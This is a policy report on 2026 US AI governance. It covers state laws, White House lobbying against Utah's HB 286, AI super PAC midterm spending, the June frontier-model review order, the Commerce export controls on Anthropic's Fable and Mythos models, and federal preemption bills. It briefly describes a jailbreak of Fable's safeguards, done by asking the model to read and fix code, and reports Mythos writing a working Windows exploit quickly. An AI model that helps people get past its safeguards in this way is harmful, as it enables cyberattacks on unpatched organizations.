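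- **Companion chatbots.** Operators must detect and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm, and tell users that they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise. A chatbot may not interact with minors unless its operator has programmed it not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage its use.
- **Hiring and employment.** Employers must tell workers and applicants when they are dealing with an AI system. This applies to systems deployed from October 1, 2027.
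- **Frontier developers.** Employees who report dangers get whistleblower protection.
- **AI-generated content.** Developers must embed data that lets people determine whether AI created or altered an image or video.

The law also deals with notices about AI-related layoffs. The state's attorney general enforces most of it.

Connecticut's employment rules are much lighter than those in Colorado's original AI Act. They do not require risk assessments or mention "algorithmic discrimination", as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out. SB 5 will require a Hartford company that screens applicants with AI to tell them so, but not to test the software for bias.

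Levy attributes the retreat from broad anti-bias laws to governors, some of them Democrats, who thought the laws were too hard on the industry. Colorado adopted a weaker law in May, after Trump had singled out its discrimination rules, but its governor had wanted one since 2024.

Both Republican and Democratic states passed chatbot rules. Levy lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that did so in the first half of 2026. Utah and Washington also adopted rules on labeling AI-generated content.

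### Utah's transparency bill

The White House's best-documented intervention was in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, at the start of the 2026 session.

Fiefia's bill resembled SB 53. A revised version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required developers of certain frontier models to write, publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. The bill applied only to models trained with the most computing power and capped penalties at $1 million, according to PYMNTS. He told colleagues that it would not interfere with how companies develop their models. A House committee approved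 it unanimously.

White House officials spoke to Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward, a source told Axios. They did not suggest any changes that would make it acceptable. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs put its opposition in writing in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It cites no federal law that the bill would violate and does not threaten a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

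House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" Utah's AI regulation bill, or put it on hold, and the House never held a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on matters that touch national security, as Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*. Schultz promised to keep studying the proposal.

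Schultz's reason has some merit, since a frontier developer's safety plan may cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. But HB 286 called for companies to disclose their plans and did not direct how the federal government should handle such threats. The White House could have proposed an amendment on that point but apparently chose not to.

The memo also angered Republicans elsewhere. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed to the exceptions in his executive order, though the child safety exception applied only to the federal law he proposed. Supporters of HB 286 put up digital billboards in Salt Lake City aimed at David Sacks, the president's AI adviser.

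The White House did not object to a second Fiefia bill, which would require companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a person. The Utah House passed the bill, and Schultz said it would "for sure" go ahead.

Defying the White House on AI does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Utah Republicans. In June he challenged a sitting state senator, Daniel McCay, in the Republican primary and won with 69 percent of the vote in the early count published by the Daily Herald. He had criticized AI industry money during the campaign and said he would keep working on AI policy, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Only about 7,300 people had voted in that count, and they may have had other reasons to replace McCay.

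### Where else the pressure worked

The White House lobbied legislators or governors in at least six Republican-led states (Florida, Louisiana, Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah), according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS summarized. The evidence that the lobbying changed the outcome is much stronger in some states than in others.

White House pressure is nearly as clear in Tennessee as in Utah. A state senator said on the Senate floor that the White House had called and asked him to remove several provisions from his child safety and transparency bill, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (2026). MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the state's frontier model bill was "gutted" after the administration intervened.

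In Florida, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an AI "Bill of Rights" that would have given parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots. The state House refused to take it up. Speaker Daniel Perez argued that Trump wanted AI rules to be a federal matter, Levy reports. DeSantis objected that the federal government was doing nothing. Trump's position was Perez's stated reason, but it could have been a pretext if Perez disliked the bill on other grounds.

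Federal money came up most directly in Missouri. A Republican there proposed making the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, and he confirmed that the White House had called him about softening the bill. According to MultiState, the proposal also met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding. The Commerce Department had not made any state ineligible for that money.

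The link is weaker in the other two states. Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations* reports that Louisiana legislators shelved several AI bills around the time the White House contacted them. Axios found that White House officials had pushed for changes to a Republican-led bill in Nebraska, and MultiState lists the state among those where frontier AI bills stalled or changed. Most bills in any legislature fail, so the timing alone does not prove that these would otherwise have passed.

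MultiState also noted that the administration concentrated its opposition on California-style safety requirements for frontier developers and let states go ahead with rules on companion chatbots. Nebraska, for example, passed a chatbot law.

The pressure changed what several Republican-led states did about frontier models, but there is no sign that it did so in Illinois. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored that state's audit law, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The law passed almost unanimously, with Republican support. Legislative leaders seem to account for the difference. In Utah and Florida, Republican speakers and majority leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they had more reason than their Democratic counterparts in Illinois to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

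### What voters told pollsters

Polls found great concern about AI and broad support for regulating it. Fiefia claimed when he announced his bill that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. This figure calls for some caution because the bill's sponsor publicized it, and few people will tell a pollster they oppose plans to protect children. In a national poll from September, 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

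Neither result measures support for preemption, because a voter who wants AI companies to publish safety plans might prefer a state law, a federal law or both. To measure that support, a pollster would have to ask whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own rules. The answers would probably depend on whether the question mentioned a federal standard to replace those rules, since a pollster could describe the same bill as "one national standard" or "a ban on state AI laws."

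The effect of wording is easy to see in polls about how much AI mattered in the midterms:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3 percent picked AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | How heavily AI and data centers weighed on your choice of candidates | More than half said heavily |

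*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses the first two polls, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites the third. The results do not contradict each other, because a voter who cares most about the cost of living can also say that AI weighed heavily, especially if the question includes data centers and the voter blames them for a higher electricity bill. But a campaign can make AI look irrelevant or decisive by quoting only one of these numbers.

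### The money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

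Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections. Both sides therefore depended heavily on people who build or invest in AI. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave a total of more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms.

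AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, concentrated on the primaries, and above all on Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act. Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

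Bores lost in June, but his defeat did little to advance lighter regulation because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack on Bores showed other politicians that backing a state AI law might hurt them politically, but also that supporters of regulation would spend even more to defend one.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that backing candidates who would win anyway earns some goodwill and produces an impressive win rate, so such rates are weak evidence of a group's power to change results.

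Leading the Future lost the one competitive race in which it spent heavily. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Another group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

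Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that the safety groups "won big", but White's list of races suggests a smaller victory. Public First spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost his seat. Its failures included Alabama, where it had put $960,000 into the primary campaign of a Republican who went on to lose, and Bores, which was by far the most expensive.

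The effect of AI money is also hard to separate from the national swing. Republicans lost almost every competitive race, so most Republicans backed by AI money lost too, whichever network it came from. At most, the results show that several million dollars could not protect a candidate in a bad year. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and had reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

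### Who won in November

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. As of December 1, they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Their majorities will let them decide which AI bills reach the floor and investigate how the administration has carried out its executive order. However, they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

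The changes in the states may matter sooner. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30 in all and their first majority since 2011. They also won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. The White House had prevailed in Utah and Florida partly because Republican leaders there were willing to defer to it, and there will now be fewer such leaders.

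Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general enforce most state AI laws, and they can also act against AI companies under other laws. In October, eight of them used consumer protection law to sue OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The change in party may matter less for AI than for other issues, because many Republican attorneys general had also defended state AI laws against the 2025 moratorium.

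### Whether AI decided any votes

Before the election, groups allied with the industry argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for wins they had not caused. Safety groups insisted that AI was a major issue. After the election, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger over data centers had contributed to Democratic victories. Hashim thought AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

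Campaigns acted as if AI mattered to voters. In almost half of the key battleground races, the House Democrats' campaign committee included AI or data centers in the messages it recommended to allied groups. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. Even a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centers. But campaigns may have used AI mainly as a new way to talk about electricity bills, jobs and corruption.

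The exit poll doesn't show that AI decided a race either, because most Democrats who said AI weighed heavily would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Showing that would require evidence that enough people switched sides or turned out because of AI to change the result, and no one has produced such evidence for a congressional seat.

The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding a single question with no candidate or party attached. They rejected data centers in 40 of the 41 measures. But those votes were about construction, and Trump had already told his advisers to leave most state laws on data centers out of their preemption proposal.

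## Washington begins to restrain the most advanced models, April to November 2026

In February 2026 the White House told Utah that a bill requiring safety plans for frontier models went against the administration's agenda. By the end of June, without any vote in Congress, President Trump had ordered a federal review process for such models, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, and OpenAI had held one back at the government's request.

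### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing to help them find and fix flaws in their software. Wider access would depend on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

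A model like this can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. Software companies routinely publish such flaws along with a fix, but many organizations take days or weeks to install it. A model this fast gives criminals much more time to attack those organizations before they install the fix.

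The leaked draft of Trump's December order dismissed catastrophic AI risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Anthropic's Mythos model made the risk from hacking harder to dismiss that way. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 5 the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Officials in Brussels were also worried, and PPC Land reported that by June 1 the European Commission had reached its own agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

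### The June executive order

Trump was due to sign an order in May at an Oval Office ceremony with technology executives, but the White House canceled the event a few hours beforehand. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly objected by phone. Critics said publicly that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site.

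The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its release to outside partners. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR, in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump settled on 30 and signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, without a public ceremony. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

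1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
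4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, though many summaries describe them as a review before public release. Trump set no limit on how long those partners could have the model before everyone else.

Every step is voluntary, and Trump wrote that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, so it does not limit agencies' existing powers under other laws.

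The administration presented the order as a partnership. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described Trump as working "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". On social media, in remarks quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the administration also denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

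The order could hardly have been mandatory. According to an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, a compulsory permit system would have needed a new statute or an existing one, and Trump cited no existing statute. Some critics wanted Congress to pass a new one. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it compulsory.

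### The order to Anthropic on June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block many hacking-related requests, and Mythos lacks some of them. Anthropic said it had set the safeguards cautiously, so they would sometimes block harmless requests.

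Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny access to both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. By the company's account, the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic (2026) later named eight other models that it said could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing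 Fable did little to keep that ability from foreigners. But this is the account of the company under investigation, and the government has not published its evidence.

Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Testing with the government therefore did not guarantee that a company could keep its model on the market.

### How export controls can reach a chatbot

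Export controls normally restrict what American companies send abroad, such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can write a public rule for a class of goods or send one company a private "is informed" letter requiring a license for a particular transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but its order to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

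The controls can apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in Seattle gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a US work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Commerce applied the same idea to Anthropic's users and employees.

This works only if letting someone use a model counts as "releasing" its technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch for ordinary users, who type a question and get an answer without seeing the model's weights. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had written in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The case for calling it a release is much stronger when foreign employees work with the weights directly.

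Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of work, and the rules still don't count it as a deemed export to give the finished program to a foreigner in the United States.

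The department's citations were also odd. It cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered all foreign nationals. It also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, which fits better.

Adding the models to the department's public list of controlled goods would have been more direct. Biden's export rule would have created a category for model weights, but the department rescinded the rule in May 2025, so it had to improvise when it wanted to restrict a model a year later.

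Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the models' answers are "informational materials" that the government may not restrict. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The terms of the models' return

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) described the partners as major companies and government agencies. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed export licenses, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

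According to the German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also worked with the government on a new filter to block the reported jailbreak.

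The clause on future models matters most because it places a continuing obligation on Anthropic that no statute or published rule imposes on its competitors. No state frontier law goes as far as Commerce did in June, and New York had dropped its ban on unsafe releases three months earlier.

Critics objected more to the method than to the idea of a government blocking a release. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Others suspected a grudge, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had designated it a supply chain risk.

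### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a limited launch. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", as quoted by the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, after a delay of about twelve days.

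The episode shows that the policy reached companies other than Anthropic. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) says it answered the question of whether Anthropic was being singled out. But a grudge against Anthropic remains possible, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own.

Some executives were unhappy enough to miss Biden-style regulation, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies can plan for a known rule more easily than for an unexpected letter from the government.

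### Is it licensing?

People on both the left and the right began to call this licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, recalled its writer's earlier warning that the June order would set up a "de facto involuntary" approval system, and said events had proved the warning correct.

Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress has made the fullest case that the government is now, in effect, licensing advanced models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center in August, he wrote that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He argued that no single step amounts to licensing, but the steps together do. The order is formally voluntary, but every developer has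 seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covers, who has seen the rules, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries more that a president could use the same power in secret, for example to delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Some bills in Congress would begin to put such oversight into law.

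In response, the administration points to the text of the June order, which disclaims licensing and lets companies decline to participate. Developers had also limited some releases before anyone asked them to. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its strongest hacking models.

Conner's description fits June well. Anthropic was under a literal license requirement for 18 days, and OpenAI waited for approval it did not legally need. Whether the description fits later events is harder to say. The best test would be a developer that refused a federal request and released its model anyway, but no such case is known.

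### What is still secret

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and chose not to publish it, but they went through it with industry representatives at the White House. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know its contents.

Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, a company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review and encouraged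 companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The exclusion of open models is a large gap. If someone releases an open model that hacks as well as Mythos, the government cannot recall the copies.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) said in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government had set up the process without legal authority "of any kind". That claim is too strong for the export controls, which were based on a statute, though a badly fitting one. The government released 132 pages in September, but according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, they disclosed very little.

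The group then narrowed its request, and on October 30 the government refused all of it. It listed 30 documents, totaling 60 pages, and said it could release no part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The document the government cites on its legal authority is a draft executive order from May 24, which it is withholding partly as legal advice.

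The other 28 documents are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They are dated June 25 to September 17, so the government was already approving partners more than a month before it finished the framework, and the process appears to have stayed in use after GPT-5.6. The list does not identify the models or partners. Protect Democracy had also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for AI companies, but the list includes no terms for joining it.

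The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is a reasonable ground for withholding the details of a hacking test, but a less convincing one for withholding the definition of a covered model or the procedure for disputing a decision. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

### Compared with the rules rescinded in 2025

The June order is closer to the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the AI Safety Institute in 2024 than to the mandatory Biden requirement that Trump revoked on his first day. Trump's framework moves the leading role from the institute, a civilian office, to the NSA. PPC Land wrote that the order closely mirrors Biden's requirement. Both address dangerous abilities, but Biden's requirement was only a duty to report.

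| | Biden's reporting duty | Trump's framework | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | None cited for the review; companies take part voluntarily | Export Control Reform Act |
| What it asked of developers | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days | A license before any foreign national could use the models |
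| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Closed models with advanced abilities and security risks | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Power to stop a release | No | No, on paper | Yes, in practice |
| Published terms | Yes | No | No; reporters obtained the letters |
| Appeal | No permission to appeal over | No known procedure; the order gives companies no enforceable rights | Lawsuits possible, on limited grounds |

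Appeals are limited because the export statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But a model's commercial lead may last only months, so most companies would rather negotiate, as Anthropic did.

Biden's threshold was crude, but a developer could work out in advance whether it applied. Under the June order, a developer has to ask the NSA, which uses a classified test. That test measures hacking ability, while Biden's reporting duty also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control. A company that stays out of the framework still does not have to report regularly to the federal government on what it is training, so the government has regained the information it lost in January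 2025 only from developers that volunteer it.

The framework does not displace state law either. It is voluntary, so it creates no federal duty that could conflict with California's SB 53. A developer that gives the NSA a model in secret must still publish a safety framework under the California law.

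## Congress debates a national standard, March to December 2026

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In 2026, members of Congress began writing such rules. Their proposals differ in what they would require of AI developers and how much state law they would displace. None had become law by early December.

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue last year, has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years, and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Because its revenue is above $500 million, California's SB 53 requires it to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. Each federal proposal would treat that duty differently.

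### The White House recommendations and the Senate drafts

In December 2025, Trump had ordered recommendations for a federal law, and the White House published them on March 20. Earlier White House documents on AI had mostly laid out strategy, but this one asked Congress for specific legislation, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It covers seven policy areas, and its aims include preempting "certain state laws", as the law firm Mayer Brown puts it in *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

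The recommendations do not bind Congress. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the recommended preemption as "targeted" and says the White House also warned against vague standards, open-ended liability and fragmented state rules.

If Congress followed this advice, the company's duty under California law to publish a framework would probably disappear. Trump had not listed that duty among the subjects his advisers should spare, and the leaked draft of his December order had attacked SB 53 by name. Any federal duty that replaced it would depend on what Congress took a "minimally burdensome national standard" to mean.

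Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had doomed the 2025 moratorium, released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability, and Section 230, which it would repeal. Since preemption was one of those priorities, her draft would probably have put California's duty at risk too. But repealing Section 230 would help the states, because a federal judge had relied on that statute to strike down California's rule on election deepfakes.

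Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would waive only federal rules. The company would still have to publish its framework in California.

A July bill from Sen. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to perform, with or without modification, tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Biden's 2023 order used very similar words but added a computing threshold. Under Warner's definition alone, a company could not tell from the size of a training run whether the law would cover the resulting model.

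### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed proposals came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and would have set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also contained auditing requirements and whistleblower protections. It would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by statute, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

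In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office named some of the laws the draft would preempt, including the California law on training data summaries that xAI had failed to block in court, and part of a California law on watermarks. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call pointed out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

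For the company in the example, though, "federalized" is a fair description. The revenue threshold was the same as California's, so the company would still have had to publish a framework, but under federal law. California's attorney general could have enforced the federal duty, but the state would have lost the power to make it stricter. If its legislators had decided in 2028 that frameworks must also set a maximum level of risk, they would probably have had to wait until the preemption expired.

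Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

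Some opponents also thought the preemption would reach further than its sponsors said. Rules about using a model are hard to separate from rules about developing it. For example, a state rule barring companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm looks like a rule about use, but a company might be able to comply only by training its model differently. The company could then argue that the state was regulating development.

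The draft also had critics on the right. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On June 9, Trahan said that she was open to changes and that "something needs to happen this year", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

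### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on July 23, with the same four colleagues. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is 74 pages long and covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines much as SB 53 does. Its duties increase with the size of the developer.

| | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents |
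| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with the government; report on risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

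A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill is stricter here than California's SB 53, which leaves the frameworks' contents largely to each company.

An auditor would check only whether a very large developer followed its own framework, while the outside assessment would also cover whether the framework's tests are adequate. For example, a framework might promise to test each model's knowledge of biological weapons with ten multiple-choice questions. The developer would pass the audit if it ran the test. An independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, would judge whether ten questions are enough.

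The organization would judge this by whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives the organization a great deal of discretion, because there is no agreed way to weigh better medical research against a small chance of a mass killing. It may also be the kind of vague standard the White House warned against in March. The bill tries to limit the problem by requiring each organization to submit its methods for approval before it gets a license.

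The assessor would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it was responding to any recommended fixes, and the assessor would then have another week to say whether the response was adequate. The public would get a redacted copy of the report. But the bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommended fixes. A company that hired an assessor, gave it access and answered its reports on time would have met its duties under that part of the bill. The pressure to improve would therefore come mainly from publicity and the government's emergency powers.

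The FRONTIER Act would give developers of all sizes 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury. The bill counts more events as incidents than California's SB 53 does. It would require developers to report unauthorized access to model weights, whereas SB 53 requires them to report a theft of weights only if it leads to injury.

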